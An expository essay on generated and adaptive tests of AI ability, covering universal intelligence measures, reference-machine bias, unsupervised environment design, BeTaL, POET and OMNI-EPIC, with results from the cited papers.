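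GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a correct program for 44.7% of the generated sequences. It did better on Wikipedia text, at 54.2%, and on one audio format, at 83.8%, even though the generated sequences had clear patterns. Yoran and colleagues found the reason by reading samples of correct programs by GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. More than 95% of the sampled programs for natural data just wrote out the sequence in full, compared with only about 20% for generated data. Neither model's correct programs were shorter on average than the output of gzip, an ordinary compression tool. Newer models would probably do better.

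The experimenters also trained their own models on a million pairs of programs and sequences from the generator. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, solved 92.5% of new generated sequences, and its correct programs averaged 56% of the length of gzip's output. It solved at most 0.1% of natural sequences of 128 numbers.

The caps account for some of that gap, since no generated program could spell out more than 125 arbitrary numbers, which rules out some natural sequences of 128. But the trained models also did badly on audio sequences of 64, well within the limit. They did better on sequences of 16, where even a model trained on only 10,000 pairs was right 27.2% of the time. The generator could produce sequences like the natural ones but hardly ever did, so training on its output prepared a model for little besides short counting and repeating patterns.

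The scores also depended on how Yoran and colleagues measured the length of a program, since the same pattern can have a short description in one language and a long one in another. For GPT-4o and Llama, they compressed the Python code with gzip. For their own models, they used an encoding designed for the small language, which gives every function the same number of bits. They found that this encoding worked better than gzip, and they attribute some of the other models' poor compression to gzip being badly suited to Python.

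### Rigging the reference machine

Switching to another reference machine changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, but description length is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so even a fixed change can have a large effect. Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. We start with a sensible universal machine and a string s of a million coin tosses. A random program will print s with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. We then build a second machine that prints s if its program is the single bit 0. If the program begins with 1, the second machine runs the rest of it as the first machine would. The second machine is still universal, because it can run any program for the first machine with a 1 added to the front. But a random program now prints s at least half the time.

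A test designer could do the same with the 8,000-bit maze program. If the one-bit program 0 stood for the mazes, half of all sampled tasks would be mazes, and the test would still cover every computable task.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the choice of weights can distort a ranking of agents. Their simplest construction makes AIXI fail. It defines an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever if it is any other. This environment gets 99% of the total weight, and all environments share the remaining 1% in the usual way. Every environment still has some weight, so the measure is as universal as before. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

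Making an arbitrary agent look highly intelligent takes more work. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, such as always doing nothing. They then define a trap environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the trap gives a reward of 0 forever. They give the trap a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

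Consider an ideal agent that holds these weights as its beliefs. While it follows the policy, the trap and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so nothing it sees can make the trap less likely. Its belief in the trap stays at

½ ÷ (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε),

which is about 99% for ε = 0.01. If it departs from the policy, it gets nothing in the trap and at most 1 otherwise, so it can expect at most ε/(1 + ε), which is just under 0.01. If it obeys, it can expect whatever the policy earns in the ordinary mixture. So it obeys for as long as the policy's prospects there are better than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call these weights the dogmatic prior, because fear of the trap holds the agent to an arbitrary doctrine. As long as it obeys, it cannot find out that the trap is not there.

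If later rewards count for less and less, only a limited number of steps has much effect on the score. With a small enough ε, the ideal agent copies the policy throughout those steps. If the test uses the dogmatic weights, the policy comes as close as we like to the highest score any agent can get, so even a policy of doing nothing can rate as almost maximally intelligent. If the test keeps its ordinary weights and AIXI has the dogmatic ones, a policy chosen for its terrible results gives AIXI almost the lowest possible score.

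A designer might promise to use only machines that can emulate some standard machine, and be emulated by it, with short programs. Leike and Hutter reply that this "just pushes the choice" back to the standard machine. Judging by their figures, the limit on program length would also have to be very strict to exclude the dogmatic machine. For ε = 1/1000, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to emulate the standard one. Emulation in the other direction takes about as many bits as describing the standard machine, the policy and ε, which is not many if the policy is to do nothing.

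The limit works better against another of their constructions, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Every program for this machine starts with m bits that scramble the agent's actions, so "left" may mean "right" at some steps but not others. Since all scramblings are equally likely, all actions have the same expected result, and every policy ties for the top score. But this machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, so it is easy to recognise as strange when m is large.

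### Averaging over all machines

One could try to average over all machines instead of picking one, giving less weight to unnatural ones. Müller looked for a way to do this that would not depend on anyone's taste. In his example, the rigged machine can emulate the sensible one with a single extra bit, but the sensible machine needs about a million bits to emulate the rigged one, because those bits must include s. He therefore proposed to count a machine as unnatural if other machines need many extra bits to emulate it.

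To measure this, he imagined a random walk from machine to machine. After a universal machine reads one bit of its program, it handles the remaining bits as some machine, possibly a different one, would. For at least one value of that first bit, the resulting machine is also universal. The walk moves to that machine, or a coin toss decides between the two if both values lead to universal machines. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares, called a stationary distribution, would be natural weights. The starting point would not matter, and rigged machines would get tiny shares because the walk would rarely reach them.

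Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. He constructed an infinite series of them in which machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The walk therefore moves from M₁ to M₂ with probability ½, from M₂ to M₃ with probability ¾, and from M₃ to M₄ with probability ⅞. The chance that a walk starting at M₁ stays in the series forever, and so never returns to M₁, is the product of all these probabilities, about 0.289. Because the walk may never return, its long-run share of time at any given machine is zero, so these shares cannot serve as weights. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

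Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In one of Müller's examples, whenever a chosen string of bits turns up in the input, the machine goes back to emulating one particular universal machine. Because the walk keeps returning there, it settles into a stationary distribution. But somebody has to choose the string and the universal machine, and different choices give different weights.

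Müller also gives a more general reason for pessimism. Take any set of machines for which the method works, and relabel all their outputs using a computable rule that swaps strings around. The method works equally well for the relabelled machines, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the original labels. He argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will run into this ambiguity. This argument covers attempts nobody has made yet, so it is less certain than his proof about the random walk, but it is hard to see how a purely mathematical method could avoid the ambiguity.

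### Whether natural machines agree

None of this shows that an honest designer would end up with a bad machine. Leike and Hutter say that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had claimed that the difference between reasonable machines would be small. If most reasonable machines gave similar rankings, a tester could safely pick any of them.

AIQ provides some evidence for this. Legg and Veness tried 2, 10 and 20 possible symbols per memory cell instead of 5. They also enlarged the observations and swapped the order in which a program writes its reward and its observation. Some changes slowed learning, but the results were otherwise much the same. They describe their work as only one data point, but find it somewhat encouraging that BF was the first and only machine they tried.

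However, all these variants are still BF. The same paper notes that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. A more convincing check would run the same agents on a machine with a different design. Legg and Veness suggest adapting the C-test's machine, which would need only instructions for reading and writing.

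Small differences probably matter too. If switching machines adds 10 bits to the description of one environment and removes 10 bits from that of another, their relative weight changes by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. These tests put much of their weight on short programs, where 10 bits can be a large part of the total. Müller similarly names artificial intelligence as a field where the constant matters, because it often deals with short strings. A bias can also be unintended, as in CoinRun, whose designers did not mean to reward agents for simply running to the right.

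Legg and Veness say that a very powerful agent would score well on any reference machine if it could first practise on samples from the test. This is plausible, since practice would show the agent which environments were common, but Chollet's objection to tests that developers can practise on would then apply. AIQ's code is public, and the environment weights that an agent would need to learn come from a very small programming language.

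So a test that samples every computable task leaves none out, but its designers still decide which tasks make up most of it. A high AIQ is evidence of wider ability than a high score on mazes, because the environments can't all be solved by the same method. It is unknown how well AIQ predicts success on tasks that people care about, and the results of trained models in the KoLMogorov Test are not encouraging. Legg and Veness consider making the reference machine resemble the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that the most likely environments would be those an agent is most likely to meet. They chose BF because a realistic machine would be far harder to develop. Its designers would have to decide which parts of the world to include.

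## Adaptive procedures and POET

Tests that sample random programs fix the weight of every task before testing begins. An adaptive procedure changes the weights during testing in response to the system's results.

Suppose a tester wants to know how large a maze must be before a solver fails, and has a program that makes square mazes in 16 sizes, from 5 by 5 to 20 by 20. If the solver succeeds at every size up to some limit and fails above it, the tester can start in the middle, go up after a success and down after a failure, and find the limit after trying at most five sizes. A tester who picked sizes at random would use many mazes that were much too easy or too hard. But both testers can choose only from the same 16 sizes, and the program always puts the exit in the bottom right corner.

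The tasks a generator can produce depend on its environment encoding, the format used to describe a task. The maze program's encoding includes a width, a height, a density and a seed, but not the position of the exit. While the encoding stays fixed, the system's results can change which tasks the generator draws and in what order, but not the range of tasks it can produce.

### Searching a simulator's settings

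Researchers who train agents call this kind of search unsupervised environment design. Michael Dennis and colleagues defined it in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They start with an underspecified environment, a simulator with some settings left free, and look for a distribution over those settings that helps a particular agent keep learning. The free settings might be the positions of walls in a maze or the friction in a physics simulation, two examples from *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022). Giving every free setting a value produces a level that an agent can play.

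A program known as the teacher picks the levels, so it needs a measure of how useful each one is. If it picked the levels where the agent scored worst, it would choose impossible ones, such as mazes with the exit walled off. Many teachers use regret instead, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. For an agent with policy π on a level with settings θ,

Regret(π, θ) = max V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ),

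where V is the expected total reward and the maximum is over all policies π*. Say that finding the exit is worth 1 point. In a maze with a walled-off exit, every policy scores 0, so the regret is 0. In a maze that the best policy always solves and the agent solves one time in five, the regret is 0.8.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) compares the underspecified environment to a level editor and aims for an agent that can handle all conceivable levels that have a solution. "All conceivable" means all the levels the editor can build. According to Minqi Jiang's thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a program generates every virtual environment, and the free settings are those that its level-making code can change. CoinRun's code could not move the coin, so no teacher could have exposed the agents that simply ran to the right.

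The search is still worth doing because there are usually far too many levels to go through. *PACE* (2026), a recent method of this kind, starts from the observation that an agent can see only a small fraction of them during training.

### Tuning a test to a chosen difficulty

*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to tests of language models. In its system, BeTaL, one language model adjusts the settings of a test until another model gets a chosen share of the answers right.

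The tester lists the settings and their permitted values, and supplies a program that turns any combination into problems with answers. The designer model then proposes a combination. If a value is outside the permitted limits, the system asks the designer again, and if that fails, it moves the value within the limits. The program makes a small batch of problems, the tested model attempts them, and the system adds a summary of the results to the designer's next prompt. After ten rounds, the system keeps the combination that came closest to the target.

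Dsouza and colleagues tried this on three tests. In the first, the model works out where particles end up on a board after a series of moves and turns. In the second, it finds a sequence of arithmetic operations that leads from one number to another, and in the third, it handles airline bookings. They set target scores of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. With GPT-5 as the designer, o4-mini's score missed the target by an average of 5.3 percentage points on the board test, 9.0 on arithmetic and 13.2 on bookings. With a random search that reused its best finds, the average misses were 8.4, 13.1 and 21.3 points. With only three repetitions, the margins of error are wide, and on the board test they are larger than the averages.

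The feedback seems to matter more than the designer's own judgment. When GPT-5 had to choose settings for the board test in a single attempt, it missed the target by an average of 45.3 points, compared with 25.4 points for settings picked at random.

However good the feedback is, the designer cannot go beyond the permitted values. The board can be at most 100 by 100 squares, and a puzzle can have at most 15 actions of each of four kinds. A model that never lost track within those limits would get full marks on every combination, so no designer could bring its score down to 25%. The arithmetic test may already show a mild form of this problem, since its largest misses came at the hardest target. Dsouza and colleagues mention that the task has degenerate solutions. In this test, subtraction and division combine a number with itself, so subtraction always gives 0 and division always gives 1,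 and a solver can often reach the required number by an easy route.

The researchers also tried to enlarge the set of combinations. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent settings for the booking test, and its suggestions included how cooperative the customer is. People then wrote the workable suggestions into the generator. With the new settings, BeTaL could come within 2 points of the target at the two harder levels. At the easier levels it missed by up to 24.4 points, compared with 15.6 for the settings people had designed. The generator's range changed in this experiment only because people rewrote the generator before the tuning began.

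Tuning also changes what a score means. If a tester adjusts a test until a model gets half the answers right, the tester learns about the model from how hard the problems had to be, not from the score of 50%.

### Searching for the worst case

An average over random tasks can hide rare failures, as it would if a generator moved the coin in only 2% of CoinRun levels. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, search for such failures directly. Their generators draw pictures with the right answers. Each generator has between 13 and 69 settings, numbers from 0 to 1 that control things like the lighting, the layout of a room and the pose of a human figure. Models must mark the pixels that belong to a chair, locate the joints of a body, or work out which way each point on a curved surface faces.

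Let ℓ(u) be a model's error on the picture with settings u, and let d be the number of settings. Nugent and Deng want to find

W = sup ℓ(u), over all u in [0, 1]ᵈ,

which is the largest error the model makes anywhere in the generator's range, or the limit that its errors approach. They cannot calculate W exactly, so they search for large errors. Their main method, called CMA-ES, draws a cloud of settings, measures the model's error on each, and then shifts and reshapes the cloud towards the settings that gave larger errors. They allow 2 million pictures per model. They also try the worst pictures found for each model on all the others.

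This search found failures that random testing missed. Models trained on random scenes to locate joints had a median error of 16 mm. Their largest error in 65,536 random test scenes averaged 114 mm, but the search found scenes with an average error of 569 mm. On the simpler chair task, the largest error from the search was about 1,200 times the largest in the random sample. The search also found bad failures in published models that had not trained on these scenes. SAM 3D Body, a model that estimates body poses from pictures, had an error of more than a metre in its worst scene.

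A smaller search during training gave models more of the scenes they performed poorly on. In one run, Nugent and Deng divided the range into 262,144 regions and counted the scenes drawn from each. The most heavily sampled 0.1% of regions supplied 176 times as many scenes as they would have under random sampling. This method reduced the worst error by a factor of 3.15 on average across four tasks, compared with training on random scenes, but the typical error rose slightly on most of them.

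The searches were not guaranteed to find the worst scene. On the chair task with 69 settings, searches against the specially trained models missed hard cases that searches against other models found. Those cases raised the largest known error of the specially trained models by a factor of 2.65.

Nugent and Deng also point out that a worst case means little unless every scene has an answer that can be determined from the picture, so they limit how much of a chair the other furniture may hide. They also leave out two upside-down poses to keep the human figures plausible. A model that always failed on handstands could still do well in this search, because the generator never produces them.

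### How POET makes obstacle courses

BeTaL tunes its test to a single model. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) presents a system, built at Uber's AI laboratory, that keeps many tasks and many solvers at once. The paper describes a simulated two-legged walker that crosses an obstacle course from left to right. A small neural network controls its hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using force, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

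Each course is a short list of numbers. Random mutations can change them up to a maximum:

| Obstacle | First value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness of the ground | up to 0.6 | up to 0.6 | 10 |

POET pairs every course with a walker. It begins with flat ground and a walker whose network has random weights, and then repeats these steps:

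1. It picks courses whose walkers score at least 200, copies them, and mutates the copies to make up to 512 new courses.
2. It tries a copy of the parent course's walker on each new course, and discards the course if the copy scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
3. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's numbers and those of the five most similar courses, including retired ones.
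4. Starting with the most novel, it tries all the current walkers on each course, pairs the course with the best of them, and checks again that the course is neither too hard nor too easy. When the population is full, the oldest courses retire.
5. It trains each walker on its own course by testing 512 slightly altered versions of the network and moving the weights towards the versions that did better.
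6. It regularly tries every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes over.

POET trains walkers at every iteration and performs the other steps at intervals. Transfer, the last step, can help in ways that are hard to plan. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. A mutation then produced a new course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker gradually learned to stand up and jump over them. POET transferred this copy back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349 with further training. The original walker had reached only 309 after the same amount of computation.

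Wang and colleagues checked whether POET was needed to solve its own courses. They took three hard courses, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, and trained new walkers on each from scratch. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of a difficult obstacle, because standing still is safer than falling. Training on a planned series of increasingly hard courses solved some of the easier target courses but not the hardest. Without transfer, POET never solved a course in the most difficult category.

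POET changes its courses as its walkers improve, but it can only change the numbers in the table. After a mutation has introduced stumps, 23 increases raise the upper limit on their height from 0.4 to the maximum of 5. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty, and that the walker's fixed body limited which obstacles it could cross. They suggested a more flexible encoding as the next step.

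### Enhanced POET

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the table of obstacles with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a type of neural network that takes a position along the course and returns the height of the ground there. The network starts very simple, so the first courses are typically flat or sloping. Mutations then change its weights and sometimes add a node or a connection. A node can apply one of several functions, including squaring and the sine. For example, a network that computes sin(x) produces evenly spaced hills, and a mutation that squares x first makes the hills get closer together along the course.

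Unlike the original encoding, CPPNs do not describe a parametric family, because the network can keep growing. Wang and colleagues say that in theory CPPNs can express any landscape at any level of detail. This is true only of landscapes with one height at each position, so the encoding leaves out overhangs, tunnels and anything that moves.

POET also needed a new way to measure novelty, since it could no longer compare lists of stump heights and gap widths. The new measure compares how walkers rank on different courses. Enhanced POET runs all current and retired walkers on a course and records their scores. It treats all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal, so differences among clear failures or easy successes don't count. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and compares these with the ranks from other courses.

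Suppose there are three walkers: a runner, a shuffler and one that lifts its knees high. On flat ground, the runner does best and the high-stepper wastes the most energy. On a course with stumps, the high-stepper does best and the shuffler worst:

| Walker | Flat ground | Stumps |
|---|---|---|
| Runner | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shuffler | 0 | −0.5 |
| High-stepper | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The differences are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the distance between the courses is √(0.25 + 0.25 + 1), or about 1.22. A gentle slope on which the walkers ranked in the same order as on flat ground would be at distance 0 from flat ground, however different the two looked. As before, a course's novelty is its average distance from the five nearest courses.

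This measure works with any encoding because it uses only scores, but it can miss some new challenges. If icy ground slowed all the walkers by the same amount, their order would stay the same and the measure would show nothing new.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether such a system is still producing anything new, called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when POET creates it, judged against all the walkers the run has produced so far, including retired ones, and if some walker eventually solves it.

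### When the courses ran out

The main experiment compared the median ANNECS count across five runs of each version. The two versions did about equally well at first. The original POET levelled off after around 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET kept finding and solving new courses until the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, though it slowed slightly after 30,000. A run of that length took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

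Wang and colleagues blame the plateau on the original encoding, which allows only a few types of obstacle with regular shapes. In a 2020 blog post with the same title as the paper, they call that encoding "intrinsically capped". They attribute the later slowdown to harder courses, on which walkers need more training before they score well enough for the courses to produce new ones. This explanation is plausible, but the paper leaves out the data behind it, and a gradual shortage of new terrain might produce a similar slowdown.

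The comparison cannot show how much the CPPN encoding contributed, because Enhanced POET also introduced a new novelty measure and a stricter rule for transfer. Wang and colleagues tested those two changes separately on the old encoding. The new novelty measure produced courses as varied and difficult as before, but needed 82% more computation. The stricter transfer rule achieved the same with about 20% less computation. Neither change seems to have made the courses more varied or difficult, which supports the view that the old encoding was the problem. However, these tests did not track ANNECS over 60,000 iterations, so the most useful missing experiment is a full-length run of the new algorithm with the old encoding.

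The encoding is still the most likely explanation for the plateau. Wang and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that the difficulty would reach a limit, so they didn't invent the explanation to fit the result. The walker's body may have contributed, but it cannot be the only cause, because the same body crossed many more courses once the terrain could vary more.

When the original POET reached its plateau, it could still have produced enormous numbers of courses that no walker had seen, because each course has a random seed that places the obstacles. But it had run out of courses that were new to its walkers in a way that mattered, and people had to write a new encoding before the system could make progress again. This is good evidence for a modest version of the regress argument, in which adaptation can exhaust the useful novelty in an encoding long before it exhausts the range of courses the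 encoding can produce.

The CPPN version lasted at least three times as long because small changes to a network can produce many kinds of terrain. The length of the program does not explain the difference between the two versions, and nobody could have calculated either figure from it. A CPPN encoding needs only a method for growing small networks, which is not obviously longer than a method for placing stumps, gaps and stairs.

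Wang and colleagues think Enhanced POET will inevitably run out of new courses that the walker could physically cross, because its world is so simple. But they attribute this limit to the obstacle courses, and say that the algorithm itself "is arguably unbounded".

That is reasonable as a description of the algorithm alone. None of its steps refers to stumps or slopes, so it would work with any encoding a program can mutate and any solvers it can score. But the algorithm cannot produce a task until someone gives it an encoding, and the regress argument applies to the two together. With a less restrictive encoding, such as tasks written as computer code, range might no longer be the problem, but the search would still have to find worthwhile tasks among a far larger number of useless ones.

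### From training to testing

POET's purpose is to train walkers. A tester who wanted to use it would have to change several things.

POET counts a course as solved after a walker has practised on it, often for many iterations. The average was about 2,200 for courses in the most difficult category of the original system. A test of generalization needs courses that the system has not trained on. Wang and colleagues took the first 80 courses solved in one Enhanced POET run and tested the walkers on each other's courses. The walkers did poorly on courses made much later than their own and had limited success even on earlier ones, which were generally easier. The walkers were specialists, and none could cross most of the courses.

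This also affects how to read the ANNECS count. A course can count as novel because POET does not yet have a specialist for it, even if one versatile walker could have crossed it along with dozens of others. The rising count shows that POET kept producing courses that were hard for its own small networks, though a stronger system might have found most of them easy.

A tester would therefore have to judge difficulty using the systems under test, or others of similar ability. The ranking method could be useful here because the tester learns something new when a course changes the order of the systems, but may learn little when the order stays the same.

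The tester would also need to know that every task is possible. POET can show this only when one of its own walkers completes the course, so it can never confirm that a course beyond their abilities has a solution. Generators that choose the answer first, like the one for linear programs, avoid this problem, but it is less clear how to do that for walking. Adaptive tests also give different systems different tasks, which makes their scores hard to compare.

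Both versions of POET also keep the same goal. Every course runs left to right, and the rewards for moving forward, staying level and saving effort never change. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the rewards could evolve along with the courses, but left this for future work. As in CoinRun, a walker that had learned only to go right would score the same as one that had learned to reach the end of the course.

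## Programs that write generators, and where new material comes from

When POET ran out of useful obstacle courses, people had to write a new encoding before it could make progress again. A defender of test generators can reply that a program should do this work too. Instead of choosing numbers for a simulator, it could write each new task, or each new generator, as code. According to the last step of the regress argument, such a program is only a longer generator, but it might still keep producing useful tasks for far longer than POET did.

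### Darwin completeness

*AI-GAs* (Clune 2019) describes a limit of POET, which Clune and his colleagues presented the same year. POET's obstacle courses could never include a door, a tire swing, a pool to swim in, a game of chess or a lesson in mathematics, and they had no sound or smell. Clune wanted an encoding that could express every possible learning environment. He called such an encoding Darwin complete, by analogy with Turing-complete languages.

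Any general-purpose programming language can describe anything that a computer can simulate. The hard part is choosing what to make with it. Clune proposed neural networks that generate the data or the world from which a second network learns. In an early experiment, one of these learned to make training images for a network that had to recognise handwritten digits. The images looked nothing like digits to people, yet the second network learned from them four times as fast as from real ones. The generator could improve because the experimenters judged it by how well the second network did on real digits. Without such a target, they would have needed another way to choose among all the images it could make.

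Clune warned that this kind of encoding might be too expressive to search, and that researchers might prefer to confine it to a physics simulator. He also said he did not know what to reward an environment generator for. His best suggestion was to reward it for new environments that meet two conditions. Systems trained in earlier environments should learn the new one faster than systems starting from scratch, which would exclude arbitrary puzzles unrelated to anything else. They should also still have something to learn in it, which would exclude environments that are too easy or too hard.

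### How OMNI-EPIC writes a task

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully, Clune et al., 2024) used a language model to choose the tasks. Earlier researchers had tried to define interesting tasks with a formula, but their searches turned up uninteresting tasks that satisfied it. Faldor and colleagues reasoned that a language model has picked up a sense of what people find interesting from the enormous amount of human writing it was trained on.

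Their system sets tasks for a simulated robot that can move forward or back, turn either way, jump or do nothing. It keeps an archive of the tasks the robot has mastered and those it has failed. The researchers started the archive with three task descriptions. One of these tasks was to cross a bridge with gaps, and in one run the robot then learned to cross a bridge with moving segments.

To make the next task, the system picks a task from the archive at random and gives the language model the ones most similar to it. The model describes a new task in plain English, in this case a bridge with both gaps and moving segments. It then writes Python code that builds the bridge, moves its segments, rewards the robot for progress and ends the attempt if the robot falls. If the code doesn't run, the model is given the error message and has up to five tries to fix the code.

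In a second check of interest, a language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards the task if the model doesn't rate it as interestingly new. The robot trains on the tasks that pass, starting from what it learned on the closest task it has already mastered. In this example, it started from the bridge with moving segments and succeeded. When the robot fails, the model can rewrite the task a limited number of times, for example by simplifying the world, before the system records the task as a failure.

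The code also contains a separate function, the success detector, which determines whether the robot has completed the described task. For the task "run forward", the detector might check whether the robot has passed a certain point, while the reward increases with the robot's speed at each moment. The robot trains only on the reward, so it has less opportunity to exploit a mistake in the detector.

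POET always rewarded its walkers for the same thing, but OMNI-EPIC can write a new goal for each task. One task can reward the robot for hitting a moving target with a ball, and the next can keep the same world but penalise any contact with the target. A robot that had learned only to kick balls at targets would fail the second task. Varying the goal removes one of the constants that hid the fault in the CoinRun agents.

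### What the experiments found

Faldor and colleagues first ran the system for 200 iterations without training a robot, assuming that the robot would master every task. Nothing moved in the three starting tasks, but the system wrote new ones with moving platforms, buttons, levers and deliveries. Many of the new tasks were similar to each other. Several required the robot to fetch an object, outdoors in one case, through connected rooms in another, and between two levels joined by a ramp in a third. Because no robot attempted these tasks, this shows only that the model could describe them in code that runs.

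They then did five shorter runs with training. In the run they describe most fully, the robot mastered 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected one as uninteresting. The system adjusted later tasks in response to the failures. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, the system wrote more tasks with platforms but left out the pushing. After the robot failed on rough terrain with obstacles, the system wrote a task with the same objective and fewer obstacles.

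Fifty people also judged whether the robot had succeeded, and they agreed with the success detector 72.7% of the time. That may be good enough for training, where an occasional wrong judgment only wastes some effort, but a test would be hard to defend if people disagreed with its results more than a quarter of the time.

To find out which parts mattered, Faldor and colleagues removed the archive in one version and every request for interesting tasks in another. They placed each task on a grid by the meaning of its description and code, then counted how many squares each version filled. The complete system filled significantly more than either of the others. But they ran each version only three times, and with so few runs, chance alone would put every run of one version ahead of every run of another once in twenty comparisons.

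The second measure extends ANNECS, the count of new and solved environments that the POET team introduced. A task now counts only if a language model also rates it as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. The complete system again did best, over five runs of each version, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. The comparison favoured the complete system, because it had already used a language model to filter its tasks by the same standard. A run of about two dozen tasks is also too short to show whether progress would level off. The original POET levelled off only after about 20,000 iterations.

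### What stays fixed

OMNI-EPIC writes code for only one physics simulator, PyBullet, so Faldor and colleagues accept that it is "not yet Darwin Complete". They suggest letting the language model write any code, including code that installs other simulators or creates new ones. Since Python can express any computation, this would remove the limit on which environments the system can generate.

The prompts, the language model, the rule for retrieving similar tasks and the standard of interest all stay the same from the first task to the last, so together they are still one finite program. That program could express every task a computer can pose, but the language model's tendencies would determine which ones it was likely to produce.

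The second check could make those habits harder to escape. A language model that overlooks some kind of task will seldom propose one. When such a task does turn up, a model with the same blind spot may rate it as uninteresting, and the system will discard it. The archive helps steer the model away from earlier tasks, but which differences count still depends on the model.

Greater freedom also makes useful tasks harder to find. Faldor and colleagues say that in a space of infinitely many environments, a search might go on producing trivial, redundant or overly complex ones forever. Jiang and colleagues foresaw three problems with having a generative model write environments as programs. Most of the programs would be malformed, those that ran would probably be nonsense, and the search might settle into one small part of the space. To avoid this, they proposed searching for the environment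 m with the highest value of

C(m, π) + a · Σ D(m, mᵢ) − Σ bₖ · G(m, sₖ).

C(m, π) measures how much a system with policy π could learn from m. The next term sums the distances between m and the best environments found so far (m₁, m₂, …), which rewards variety. The last term sums the distances between m and seed environments (s₁, s₂, …) that people chose because they resemble tasks that matter. The weights a and bₖ set how much each consideration counts.

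The last term keeps the search away from nonsense by holding it near examples that people supplied. OMNI-EPIC does much the same with its starting tasks and a language model that selects interesting new ones. Both systems avoid searching an unmanageably large space by staying close to what people have already thought of.

### Tasks that nobody wrote down

Although this seems to concede the regress argument, the argument's first step now looks doubtful. That step is the claim that a generator's designers settled every line of it. OMNI-EPIC's designers wrote its prompts, but nobody chose the numbers inside its language model. A training process set them by working through text from millions of people. Llama3-8B, a small language model, has 8 billion such numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 128 billion bits, 16 million times the length of the maze program. Nobody could list the tasks that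 such a model might write, let alone prepare a solution for each.

If a test's value depends on how long its description is and whether anyone knows it, a language model that writes tests is a great improvement on the maze program. But the tested system may also have learned the description in some form. OMNI-EPIC's robot learned only by trial and error in the simulator, not from text, so the language model's ideas about bridges, levers and deliveries came from outside the robot's experience. If the tested system is another language model, it has probably trained on much of the same text as the model that wrote the test.

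Language models seem to have similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes an experiment in which 25 models each answered open-ended requests 50 times. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average, and answers from two models were sometimes more alike than two answers from the same model. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally less alike than answers to the same request. They found that some similarity remains after allowing for this, but that suitable prompts reliably make answers more varied. They leave open whether the problem is real.

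A model can fail a test it wrote itself. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had GPT-4o invent tasks and then attempt them. One task was to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o reversed and capitalised the words but did not replace "dog". It did solve a logic puzzle with 17 clues that the researchers could not find online. People can also set themselves a long multiplication and get it wrong, and a few lines of code can check the answer.

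Shared text makes a test weak evidence of how a model copes with unfamiliar ideas, because models already have the ideas in the tasks. It doesn't make the test easy, though, and a model-written test can still be a good way to look for mistakes.

Training experiments suggest the same. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that a model that sets itself problems without outside documents tends to recycle concepts it already knows. In *SPICE* (2025), one model both writes and answers questions, but it sees the source document only when writing them. Models trained this way improved at reasoning across a broad range of tasks. They improved much less without the documents, apparently because the questions stopped keeping pace with the solver's ability.

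### How varied and how sound model-written tests are

Lu and colleagues built Automated Capability Discovery, a program that writes small generators. Each task it proposes is a piece of Python code with several examples, instructions and a way of scoring. As in OMNI-EPIC, a language model compares each proposal with earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new.

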